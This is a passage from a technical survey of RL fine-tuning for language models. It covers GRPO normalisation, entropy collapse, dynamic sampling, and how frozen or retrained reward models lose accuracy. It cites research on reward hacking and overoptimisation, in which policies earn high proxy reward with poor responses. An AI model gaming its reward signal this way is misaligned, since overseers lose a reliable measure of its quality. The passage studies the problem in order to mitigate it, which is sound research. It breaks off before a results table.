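| 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1.75 | 0.433 | −1.73, +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 |
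| 1.97, 2, 2, 2 | 1.9925 | 0.013 | −1.73, +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Between the first two groups, the response with a score of 1 goes from strongly reinforced to equally strongly discouraged because the baseline has moved. In the third group, the worst response is only 0.03 points behind the others, yet it gets the same advantage as a response that is a full point behind. In the fourth, the formula gives 0/0, which implementations typically turn into zero by adding a small constant to the denominator. The prompt then contributes nothing to the update, apart from any KL penalty.

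As the policy's responses become more alike, more groups will resemble the third row. The difference between a score of 1.97 and a score of 2 may be within the reward model's error, but GRPO's normalization turns it into advantages as large as those from a wide gap.

Right-or-wrong rewards limit this problem. Bay and Yearick show that, with k correct answers in a group of G, the GRPO update on a prompt equals

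σ · (average gradient of correct answers − average gradient of incorrect answers), where σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Here each answer's gradient is ∇ log π, and σ is the group's standard deviation. The update is therefore largest when the answers split evenly and zero when they all agree. In a group of four, σ is either zero or at least 0.433, so dividing by a nonzero σ magnifies a score gap by at most about 2.3 times. With the continuous scores of a learned reward model, σ has no such minimum.

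Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division, would give the worst response an advantage of −0.75 in the second group and about −0.02 in the third. Lambert points out that dropping the division also reduces the weight of hard problems that the policy solves only once or twice in a group, and these may be the most useful ones.

### Running reward normalisation and clipping

Some implementations normalize scores with a running mean and standard deviation before computing advantages. Subtracting the mean makes little difference, since the baseline would remove it anyway, but dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the advantages. Suppose the running standard deviation falls from 1.0 to 0.5 as the responses grow more alike. The gap between B and C then counts as 1 point early in training and 2 points later. If the KL penalty stays on its original scale, this has the same effect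 as halving β.

Clipping limits extreme scores, which protects the policy from occasional erratic outputs of the reward model. Its effect changes during training. At the start of our example, the scores have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.67, so C's normalised score is 2.24, and a limit of 2 would reduce it to 2. After two updates, C's normalised score is 0.94, so the same limit has no effect on it.

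A fixed cap on raw scores, by contrast, removes the differences between responses that score above it. With a cap of 5, responses scoring 5.5 and 7 both count as 5. This hardly matters while such scores are rare, but once the policy reaches them regularly, it can no longer learn to prefer the better of two responses above the cap.

Normalisation can still be worth using despite these side effects. In the coding experiment at the end of the previous section, normalising advantages prevented nearly all of the drop in PPO's success rate.

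### Falling entropy

A policy's entropy measures how spread out its next-token probabilities are, averaged over the tokens it writes. Entropy is zero when, at every step, a single token has all the probability. As entropy falls, the policy's responses to the same prompt tend to become nearly identical.

In the three-response example, the chance that four rollouts are all the same is 14% at the start. It drops to 4% after one update, when the probabilities are more even, but reaches 68% after five. By then the policy samples C about 91% of the time, so most groups contain no comparison to learn from.

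Nearly all the recent measurements of falling entropy come from training with verifiable rewards. *DAPO* (2025), which trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, found that entropy fell quickly under both PPO and GRPO, and that some groups contained almost identical responses. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) reports a search agent whose entropy collapsed early, at step 30. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) states that as rollouts become more alike, group advantages distinguish less well between them and training stagnates.

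PPO's clipping is part of the cause. With the usual limit of 20%, the objective gives no incentive to raise a token's probability from 1% to above 1.2% on a single batch, whereas a token at 90% can rise to 100%. *DAPO* therefore raised the upper limit to 28% and left the lower one at 20%, which kept entropy from collapsing. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removed each limit in turn and found that entropy rose without the upper limit and fell without the lower one.

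*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies the number of off-policy updates and the diversity of the training data, as well as clipping, as factors that affect entropy. *UloRL* (2025) attributes the fall in entropy to continued training on tokens the model has already mastered. Excluding tokens in correct responses that already had a probability above 99% stopped entropy from falling in all three models tested.

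Some decline in entropy is a normal part of learning. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports an empirical formula from Cui and colleagues, R = −a · exp(H) + b, in which performance R rises as entropy H falls. If the formula held until entropy reached zero, performance would peak at b − a.

Entropy is also a poor guide to model quality. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of problems on the MATH500 benchmark even though its training method had driven entropy close to zero early on. Another 7-billion-parameter run used Clip-Cov, a method designed to prevent entropy collapse, and its score fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Its responses had started reaching the length limit and almost every answer was wrong, so most updates had no differences in reward to help the policy recover.

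### Prompts that are too easy or too hard

With right-or-wrong rewards, a group has zero reward variance whenever its responses are all correct or all incorrect, even if the responses themselves differ. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance of this in a group of G responses is p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a group of eight, it is 0.8% at p = 0.5 and 43% at p = 0.9.

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, using the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on each problem. Groups of four would have zero variance 59% of the time, groups of eight 44% and groups of 64 17%. The model got the same result in all 64 recorded attempts on about 11% of the problems. These figures describe one fixed model, and the proportion of zero-variance groups changes during training. *DAPO* found that the share of prompts with only correct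 answers kept rising, which left fewer useful prompts in each batch and made the gradient noisier.

*DAPO* addresses this with dynamic sampling. The trainer keeps generating groups, discarding those that are all correct or all incorrect, until the batch is full. Adding this step raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50, the largest gain of any change in the paper. It was also the last change added, so the result doesn't show how much it would help without the others.

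The extra sampling can take a lot of compute. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that getting at least one correct and one incorrect answer takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 attempts on average, where p is the probability of a correct answer. That is 3 attempts at p = 0.5, about 10 at p = 0.1 and 100 at p = 0.01. This extra compute may not show in published training curves, because they usually count policy updates rather than samples. *DAPO* reports that the extra sampling hardly affected its total training time, since the run needed fewer updates and a few very long responses took up most of the generation time anyway.

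Other teams found dynamic sampling less worthwhile. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trained a model to judge image quality, had zero variance in 15.75% of its GRPO groups. Dynamic sampling removed them all and slightly improved the results, but it needed 1.87 times as many rollouts and about 40% more time per epoch, so the final system went back to GRPO. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, and after that dynamic sampling held back further improvement. The paper suggests that the filter may remove all the correct responses and leave only worse ones to compare. *DAPO*'s published rule keeps or discards whole groups, so it can't do this, and the paper may have tested a different filter.

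Another, subtler objection is that dynamic sampling on hard prompts amplifies the average advantage of incorrect responses much more than that of correct ones, as *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) proves. Suppose the policy solves a problem 5% of the time and generates groups of eight. An incorrect response usually lands in a group with no correct answer, where its advantage is zero. Dynamic sampling discards those groups, which multiplies the average advantage of incorrect responses by about 3.3 and hardly changes that of correct ones. The policy therefore learns more about avoiding the wrong answers it sampled than about repeating the rare right one.

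*Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) proposes a method that uses less computation. It samples responses in stages and stops once it has a correct one. If every attempt fails, it substitutes a correct response from earlier in training, so some of the training data is off-policy.

Dynamic sampling also makes the prompts non-stationary, because the filter selects them by the policy's current success rate.

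A learned reward model gives continuous scores, so exact ties are rare. *DAPO*'s filter would therefore keep nearly every group, including groups with scores like 1.97, 2, 2, 2, whose differences may be mostly noise. A team using such a reward model would instead have to set a minimum spread, based on some idea of the smallest score difference the model can reliably detect.

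## Why does a frozen reward model become less accurate as training proceeds?

A team usually trains its reward model on comparisons between responses from the SFT model or other early policies. Once the reward model is frozen, its error on each response stays the same. But its accuracy is an average over responses, weighted by how often the policy produces each one.

Training makes high-scoring responses more common, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model overrates them.

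Researchers detect this loss of accuracy by comparing two scores. The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, in this case the reward model's score. The gold reward is a more trusted score that they use only as a check. Overoptimisation is the stage when the proxy reward still rises but the gold reward stalls or falls.

### One wrong score in the three-response example

Suppose the reward model scores A and B correctly but still gives C a score of 2, when C's gold reward is only 0.5. B is then the best response, with a gold reward of 1. The updates depend only on the proxy reward, so the probabilities change exactly as before.

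| Updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of C | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Mean proxy reward | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.29 | 1.62 | 1.81 |
| Mean gold reward | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Gap between them | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 1.02 | 1.24 |
| Ranking accuracy | 89% | 71% | 47% | 26% | 13% |

The reward model overrates C by 1.5 points in every column. The gap is 1.5 times the probability of C, so it grows only because the policy gives C more often.

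Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs of different responses, drawn from the current policy, that the reward model orders correctly. The reward model misorders only the pair B and C. That pair makes up 11% of the comparisons at the start, when most responses are A, and 87% after four updates.

The gold reward rises at first because C mostly replaces A, which is worse. By the fourth update A has almost disappeared, and C can only gain probability from B. For small updates, the mean gold reward changes in proportion to the covariance between proxy and gold rewards under the current policy. This covariance is about 0.23 at the start, 0.06 after two updates and −0.03 after three. Training therefore helps as long as the responses the policy currently writes tend to be better when they score higher, even if the reward model misranks some of them.

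With more updates, the gold reward would settle at 0.5, below its peak but above its starting value of 0.35. An overoptimised policy can therefore be better than the initial policy. This one would still be far from the best possible policy, which would always give B and earn 1.

### Responses that the reward model has rarely seen

In this example, the SFT model already gave C 10% of the time, so the comparisons could have included it. Many real errors probably involve much rarer responses. If the SFT model writes a kind of response once in a million times, a dataset of 100,000 comparisons has an 82% chance of containing no example of it. The reward model then has to extrapolate, and nothing in its training data would reveal a mistake.

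Collecting more comparisons of the SFT model's responses may not be enough to keep the reward model accurate. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly. Training then finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on the SFT model's responses, but a later policy writes different responses, for which other parameters would generally be better. Even unlimited comparisons from the SFT model would only identify the first set of parameters more precisely. Statisticians call this covariate shift under misspecification. The argument depends on the reward model's limited capacity, because if some setting of its parameters were exactly right, unlimited data covering every response could find it.

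The paper illustrates this with a policy that chooses points on a plane, where the true reward has many peaks and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. The reward model ranked pairs from the initial policy well, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. In summarisation runs with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, PPO with a frozen reward model stalled after about 100,000 rollouts. An inaccurate reward model may not be the only cause of the stall, because PPO did better with the same frozen model when the KL penalty used a more recent reference policy.

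Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured how much a reward model's accuracy depends on whose responses it ranks. They trained several reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and used a high-quality public reward model to provide the gold labels. The table shows two of the reward models they trained.

| Responses used to train the reward model | Accuracy on dataset responses | Accuracy on the initial policy's responses |
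|---|---|---|
| An existing dataset | 76.2% | 58.7% |
| The initial policy's own | 63.0% | 66.0% |

The first model would do much better on a benchmark built from the existing dataset, but it is worse at ranking the responses it would have to score in RL. Razin and colleagues found that models like the first tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy earns a high proxy reward with poor responses. They took these measurements before RL began, so the table shows that accuracy depends on the source of the responses, but it doesn't show how fast accuracy declines during a run.

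### A bound on the gap

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on how large the average error can become. Let e be the learned reward minus the gold reward for a prompt and response. Let D_train be the distribution of prompts and responses on which the reward model was trained, and D_θ the distribution under the current policy. Then

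|E_θ[e]| ≤ C(θ) · √(E_train[e²]), where C(θ) = √(1 + χ²(D_θ ‖ D_train))

The left side is the gap between mean proxy and mean gold reward. On the right, the second factor is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its own training distribution, and C(θ) measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution. The proof takes three steps:

1. Let w be the ratio of a response's probability under D_θ to its probability under D_train. Weighting by w turns an average over one distribution into an average over the other, so E_θ[e] = E_train[w · e]. This requires D_train to give some probability to everything the policy can write.
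2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |E_train[w · e]| is at most √(E_train[w²]) · √(E_train[e²]).
3. The average of w under D_train is 1, so E_train[w²] equals 1 plus the variance of w. That variance is the definition of the χ² divergence.

After two updates in the three-response example, w is 0.29 for A, 1.18 for B and 4.71 for C. The average of the squares, weighted by the starting probabilities, is 2.68, so C(θ) is its square root, 1.64. The root-mean-square error at the start is √(0.1 × 1.5²), or 0.474. Multiplying the two gives a bound of 0.78, compared with an actual gap of 0.71. After four updates the bound is 1.25 and the gap is 1.24. The bound is close to the gap because C, the only overrated response, is also the response whose probability has grown most, which is nearly the worst case for Cauchy–Schwarz.

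Tang and colleagues also show that C(θ) is at most the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for the policy. A reward model can therefore lose accuracy even before the first policy update if the RL prompts differ from those in the preference data.

#### The other two error terms

The full theorem compares the objective that a team measures with the one it wants, so it includes two more sources of error. The first is sampling error, because the team has only n prompts and K rollouts per prompt. With probability at least 1 − δ, and with rewards between 0 and 1, it is at most

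(1 + 2βτ) · (√(ln(4/δ) / 2n) + √(ln(4/δ) / 2nK))

β is the KL coefficient, and τ is a limit that some implementations place on the log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy. With β = 0.05, τ = 10, 1,000 prompts, eight rollouts per prompt and 95% confidence, this comes to about 0.13.

The other term is the error from limiting the log-ratio, which is called KL clipping. This error is at most β times the average amount that clipping removes. For example, clipping a log-ratio of 12 to 10 contributes 2β before averaging. More prompts and rollouts reduce the sampling error, but not the clipping error or the reward-shift error.

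#### Why the bound can't predict a failure

The bound depends on the size of the errors but not their direction. If C's gold reward were 3.5 instead of 0.5, the reward model would underrate C by 1.5 points, and the bound would be the same after every update. But the policy's average gold reward would rise with each update, from 0.65 to 3.05 after four.

The gap can grow even as the policy improves. In the original version of the error, it grew from 0.15 to 1.02 over the first three updates while the gold reward was still rising.

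For a language model, the bound is also likely to be very loose. If the prompts are the same and the reward model's training responses came from the reference policy, 1 + χ² is at least exp(KL), so C(θ) is at least exp(KL/2). At a KL divergence of 10 nats, C(θ) is at least 148. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, the bound would then be useful only if the root-mean-square error were below 0.7% of the scale. Teams can't normally check this, because the error is measured against the gold reward, which can't be read directly from preference labels.

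### How the gold reward changes with KL

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the foundational measurements of overoptimisation in RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of policy responses and held back 10% for testing. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then used PPO without a KL penalty to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy.

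They also tested best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. It generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With both methods, the gold reward first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gains in gold reward fit these curves:

Best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

RL: d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. (Gao and colleagues write them as α and β, but this β is not the KL coefficient.) The RL curve peaks at ln d = a/b − 1, where the gain is b · d. The gain returns to zero at ln d = a/b, where d is e times its value at the peak. If the curve holds that far, a policy has lost everything it gained by the time its KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. For best-of-n, the factor is 4.

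#### The effect of reward-model size

In the RL runs, the same value of *a* fitted reward models of every size, while *b* shrank smoothly as the reward model grew. A small change in *b* moves the peak substantially. With illustrative values of *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, the gold reward peaks at 7.4 nats with a gain of 1.36. Reducing *b* to 0.4 moves the peak to 20 nats and raises the gain to 1.79.

More preference data also helped, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size performed close to chance. Training on four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, but four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one.

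The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, although the larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from RL. This result is tentative because it compares only two policy sizes.

#### Noise or extrapolation?

Gao and colleagues explain the two constants with a distinction from earlier work on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. In the regressional form, the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, so selecting for high scores partly selects for noise. If the noise and the gold reward are both normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls.

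Gao and colleagues instead attribute most of the observed fall to the extremal form, in which the policy reaches responses outside the reward model's training distribution, where a relationship that held within that distribution no longer holds. They link the extremal form to b, and the regressional form to the difference between a and the slope of the proxy reward. This account fits the finding that larger reward models have a smaller b, but Gao and colleagues didn't test the two causes separately.

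#### How well the curves hold up

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The evidence for the exact RL curve is weaker. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the RL curve to DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold reward. The RL curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n form, fitted about as well. The rise and fall in gold reward therefore seem more general than the logarithm in the RL formula.

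RL also uses far more KL than best-of-n does for the same gain, so a safe KL value for one method is little guide to a safe value for the other. The gold reward in Gao and colleagues' study was itself a neural network, related to the proxies whose training data it labelled. The study therefore can't measure errors the gold and proxy models share, or cases in which human labels fail to reflect what people want.

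Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, fill in the effect of data, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe with a formula. They find that the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, KL budget))

where M is the number of comparisons and the KL budget is the largest divergence allowed. The reasoning starts from a property of the normal distribution: the best of N random draws is about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. A budget of k nats lets a policy choose roughly the best of e^k responses, but M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data say nothing about the rest. Beyond a budget of about ln M, the policy has more freedom than the comparisons can guide.

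By this formula, the amount of optimisation that is safe grows slowly with the amount of data. Increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises ln M from 8.0 to 12.6, so a hundred times as much data supports a KL budget about 58% larger and a gain about 25% larger. However, the theory treats the gold rewards of different responses as independent, while a real reward model can generalise from one response to similar ones.

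In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons for much smaller proxies. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and plain ln M explained 99.0%, which is too close to distinguish between them. For the larger proxies, the square root fit better when the labels had no noise. All the tests used best-of-n or a calculation that reweights sampled responses, and none trained a policy, so it remains unclear whether the same rule holds for PPO or GRPO.

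### Which errors matter?

Gao and colleagues' curves show the combined effect of all a reward model's errors. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ask which individual errors do harm. In their analysis, the policy gradient generally lowers the probability of a response whose proxy reward is below the policy's starting average, so the exact score rarely matters. The exception is a very good response that the reward model wrongly scores this low, because the policy then learns to avoid it.

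Errors on very improbable responses are also mostly harmless at first, because these responses contribute so little to the gradient that the policy changes almost as it would without the errors. This makes errors on once-in-a-million responses less of a concern, but only in short runs, because in Shang and colleagues' proof the initial probability has to be exponentially smaller the longer training lasts. An error may therefore be most dangerous when the response is too rare for the comparisons to correct the error but common enough for RL to find the response. RL can also reach rare responses indirectly, by reinforcing others with similar features.

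Some reward model errors help training. Suppose A, B and C have the original gold rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but their starting probabilities are 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01. If each response has its own logit, the expected gradient (probability times advantage) is 0.204 for B and 0.017 for C. B's logit grows 12 times as fast as C's, so the policy may spend a long time giving B, the mediocre response. If the reward model wrongly scored B at 0, B's logit would fall slightly and C's would grow at 0.020, so the policy would shift towards C, the best response, from the start.

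Shang and colleagues prove their results for a single prompt, a simplified policy and exact gradients. They used the theory to design accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful mistakes. In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually predicted the result of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes weak.

A perfectly accurate reward model can also be poor to train on. Razin and colleagues made one by shrinking the differences between gold scores while keeping their order. The policy's responses got such similar scores that the gold reward rose more slowly than it did with several less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models even raised the gold reward more than training on the gold reward did. In long runs this advantage can reverse, because with a learned reward model the gold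 reward levels off sooner and may fall.

A policy change does not always make the reward less accurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on questions with known answers. The reward was a judge's estimate of whether each response was correct, and the paper compared it with the answer key on all 25,600 rollouts. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, and the gap showed no sign of widening as it did in the three-response example. Overoptimisation could still appear in a longer run, and open-ended requests have no answer key that would reveal it.

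## Does updating the reward model during training solve the problem?

The obvious remedy for an outdated reward model is to collect comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain on them. This idea predates RLHF for language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play video games and control simulated robots, and collected comparisons of short clips of the agents' behavior throughout training. When they collected all the comparisons at the start instead, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies.

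Later, teams training chat models made relabelling routine. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained new reward models and policies roughly every week on fresh feedback. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes weekly batches of comparisons that kept the reward model up to date with the latest policy.

Fresh labels do help, but they also make the objective non-stationary.

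### The objective now changes too

In the version of the three-response example where the reward model gives C a score of 2 but C's gold reward is 0.5, the mean proxy reward after two updates is 1.29 and the mean gold reward is 0.59. If the team then labels enough pairs from the current policy for the retrained reward model to score C correctly, the mean proxy reward drops to 0.59, although the policy hasn't changed. Two more updates with the corrected scores raise the mean gold reward to 0.74, whereas two with the frozen reward model would have lowered it to 0.57.

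Reward model scores have an arbitrary offset, so that drop, which looks like a severe failure on a training curve, could just as easily have been a rise. A retrained model that scored the responses 10, 11 and 10.5 would fit the same labels equally well, and the mean would rise to 10.59. Retraining can also change the spread of scores, which changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. PPO's critic learned to predict the old scores, so its predictions are now off by the size of the shift.

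To compare checkpoints from before and after a reward model update, a team has to score both sets of rollouts with the same reward model or measure both policies' win rates against a fixed set of responses.

### Errors that affect the next labels

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies changes in a learner's inputs caused by its own outputs. When the reward model is frozen, only the policy's training data shift in this way. Updating the reward model on newly labelled responses makes its training data shift too, because its scores shape the policy that writes those responses.

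This feedback can help correct an overrated response, but it makes an underrated one harder to correct. At the start of the example, 18% of random pairs compare C with a different response. If the reward model overrates C, that share rises to 50% after two updates, so the next labels are more likely to expose the error. Suppose instead that C is the best response but the reward model scores it −1. After two updates, the policy produces C only 1.4% of the time and the share of pairs comparing it with a different response falls to 2.7%, which leaves far fewer labels that could correct the error.

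*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) connects relabelling to performative prediction, the study of models that change the data they are meant to predict. A reward model is performatively stable if retraining it on responses from a policy optimised against it leaves it unchanged. A stable reward model can still be wrong. If it underrates a response so badly that the policy never produces it, new comparisons won't include that response and so won't correct its score.

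Repeated retraining may not reach a stable reward model. An existing theorem guarantees that retraining converges if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the distribution of responses. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally breaks this condition, since a small change in the rewards can lead to a very different policy.

### What to keep from one round to the next

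A team that repeats RLHF has to decide which comparisons to train on, which reward function to optimise and where to restart the policy. Wolf and colleagues tested several options for each.

The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and a 410-million-parameter policy. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new proxy reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, from the same starting checkpoint and ran PPO for 6,000 steps. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

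| Decision | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | All rounds, the latest round, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds | All rounds worked best |
| Reward function | The latest model, the mean or minimum score of all models so far, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Starting policy | The SFT model, the latest policy, or a mixture of weights | The SFT model was the most reliable |

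In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the SFT model, and fell below zero. By the fourth round, with the policy restarting from the SFT model, the gold reward stayed positive at those distances for all three ways of choosing the comparisons. The gap between proxy and gold reward shrank over the rounds, but the gains diminished after the third, and some overoptimisation remained in the fourth.

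Mean scores don't show all of the remaining disagreement. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, after rescaling both to mean zero and variance one so that a change of scale wouldn't count. Within each round, the two distributions diverged again once the policy produced responses unlike those used to train that round's reward model. Relabelling raises the reward model's accuracy, but the accuracy then declines again as the policy changes.

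#### Old comparisons

Keeping all the comparisons gave the highest gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round it also gave the reward model four times as much data, so part of the advantage probably comes from quantity. Using recent data also matters, because a reward model trained only on the latest round prevented the collapse with no more data than the first-round model had. That configuration had only four seeds.

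The three-response example suggests why old comparisons remain useful. Once the policy has almost stopped giving A, new pairs contain hardly any evidence that A is bad. A policy that restarts from the SFT model gives A 60% of the time, so it needs a reward model that still scores A correctly.

Training on a fixed-size sample from all rounds worked slightly better than training on the latest round alone, with the same amount of compute. Including each prompt exactly once in the sample made only a modest difference.

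#### Combining reward models

Averaging the scores of all the reward models so far did not significantly improve on using the latest one, and it required running every model during PPO. Averaging their weights into a single model avoided this but performed about the same.

The choice mattered more with 160-million-parameter reward models. The mean and minimum scores both improved substantially, and by the fourth round they came close to the result of keeping all the data.

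#### Where the policy restarts

Continuing from the latest policy worked worst. These runs overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with mean gold reward at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to falling entropy, which leaves the policy with few alternatives to learn from even when the new reward model is better.

Restarting each round from the SFT model avoids carrying over damage from earlier rounds, but it discards whatever the previous policy had learned. A compromise is to start from weights partway between the previous round's starting and final policies. Performance improved steadily with this method, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

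The experiment probably exaggerates both the problem and the benefit of relabelling. The first reward model was trained on only about 1,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 performed close to chance. The KL penalty was also weak. Its coefficient was 0.0001, so a policy 200 nats from its reference was penalised by only 0.02 points. With a better first reward model and a stronger penalty, relabelling would have a smaller problem to fix.

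### Updating every 400 batches or every batch

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* tests relabelling on a much larger model, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulates the human choices. The paper's periodic scheme matches the combination that worked best for Wolf and colleagues. Every 400 batches of 64 choices, it trains a new reward model on all the choices so far and a new policy starting from the SFT model, or about eight rounds for 200,000 choices. Shorter periods give better results, according to the paper, but each additional round requires training both models again.

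The online scheme avoids the restarts by adjusting the existing reward model and policy after every batch. That would be about 3,100 adjustments over 200,000 choices. Both schemes achieved much higher win rates than offline RLHF with the same number of choices.

Keeping the reward model up to date did not make training stable. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Returning to a checkpoint from before the collapse, or lowering the learning rate to delay the collapse, gave worse final policies than the paper's remedy, which it calls an affirmative nudge.

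The nudge is a small positive constant added to each reinforcement signal. In this algorithm, the signal for a response is the reward model's estimate of the probability that it beats another response, minus one half. Each pair appears in both orders, so if one response has a 70% chance of winning, the two signals are +0.20 and −0.20. A nudge of 0.01, for example, would make them +0.21 and −0.19.

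The paper shows that adding a constant to every signal prevents the collapse, but not how it does so. The constant would leave the expected policy gradient unchanged if the responses were ordinary samples from the current policy. But the trainer draws sixteen responses per prompt and mostly uses pairs of high- and low-scoring ones, so the constant's effect no longer cancels exactly.

#### Choosing which responses to label

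A third scheme is online in the same way but chooses response pairs for labelling by how uncertain the reward model is about them. It adds 100 small networks to the reward model and selects, from sixteen responses, the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most.

This should help with underrated responses. When C's probability has fallen to 1.4%, a random pair compares C with another response 2.7% of the time, but a set of sixteen responses contains at least one C about 20% of the time. If the networks disagree about C, most of those sets could yield a useful comparison. The method still can't find a response that the policy no longer samples.

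This scheme matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 choices while using fewer than 20,000. The more than tenfold reduction came from combining online updates with uncertainty-based selection, not from online updates alone. The paper's claim of a thousandfold reduction at a million choices is extrapolated from fitted curves.

In these experiments, the same simulator supplied the labels and judged the final policies, so the results measure how well each scheme follows its labeller. If human labellers consistently preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, every retrained reward model would learn that preference. A team using human labellers would also have to wait for them to make 64 choices before each online update.

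### Correcting the reward model without new labels

New human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so some researchers try to adapt the reward model using the comparisons they already have. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* builds on the argument, described in the previous section, that a misspecified reward model's best parameters depend on which policy's responses it has to score.

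In symbols, let L_π(θ) be the expected loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs from policy π. Let θ° minimise this loss for the SFT model and θ* minimise it for the current policy. Then

L_current(θ°) ≥ L_current(θ*)

and the two sides usually differ once the policy has moved. Because more comparisons from the SFT model only bring the reward model closer to θ°, statisticians call it an inconsistent estimate of θ*, and a policy gradient computed from its scores is generally inconsistent too.

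The remedy is importance weighting, which makes each old comparison count in proportion to how much more often the current policy would produce it. For a pair of responses y₁ and y₂, the weight is

w = [π_current(y₁) / π_SFT(y₁)] · [π_current(y₂) / π_SFT(y₂)]

The probability of the prompt and the probability that a person prefers y₁ appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. In the three-response example, after two updates, comparisons of B with C have a weight of 5.5 and comparisons of A with B have a weight of 0.35. The retrained reward model is therefore fitted mainly to distinguish B from C, which is the distinction now needed to train the policy.

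With real responses, these weights become unmanageably large. If the current policy makes every token in two 106-token responses 5% more probable, the pair's weight is about 31,000, and a handful of such pairs would determine the whole reward model. The paper's error bound grows in proportion to the largest possible weight, W, and its statistical-noise term is proportional to W divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. Doubling W therefore requires four times as many comparisons to keep that term the same.

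#### Schedule and results

In theory, the reward model needs retraining after every policy update, but the researchers retrain it every 100,000 rollouts. Each time, they also make the current policy the new reference policy and reset the critic and the optimiser's running averages, but not the policy itself.

The table gives win rates against the datasets' reference responses, judged by an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. The corrected runs had three stages, so the reward model was retrained twice.

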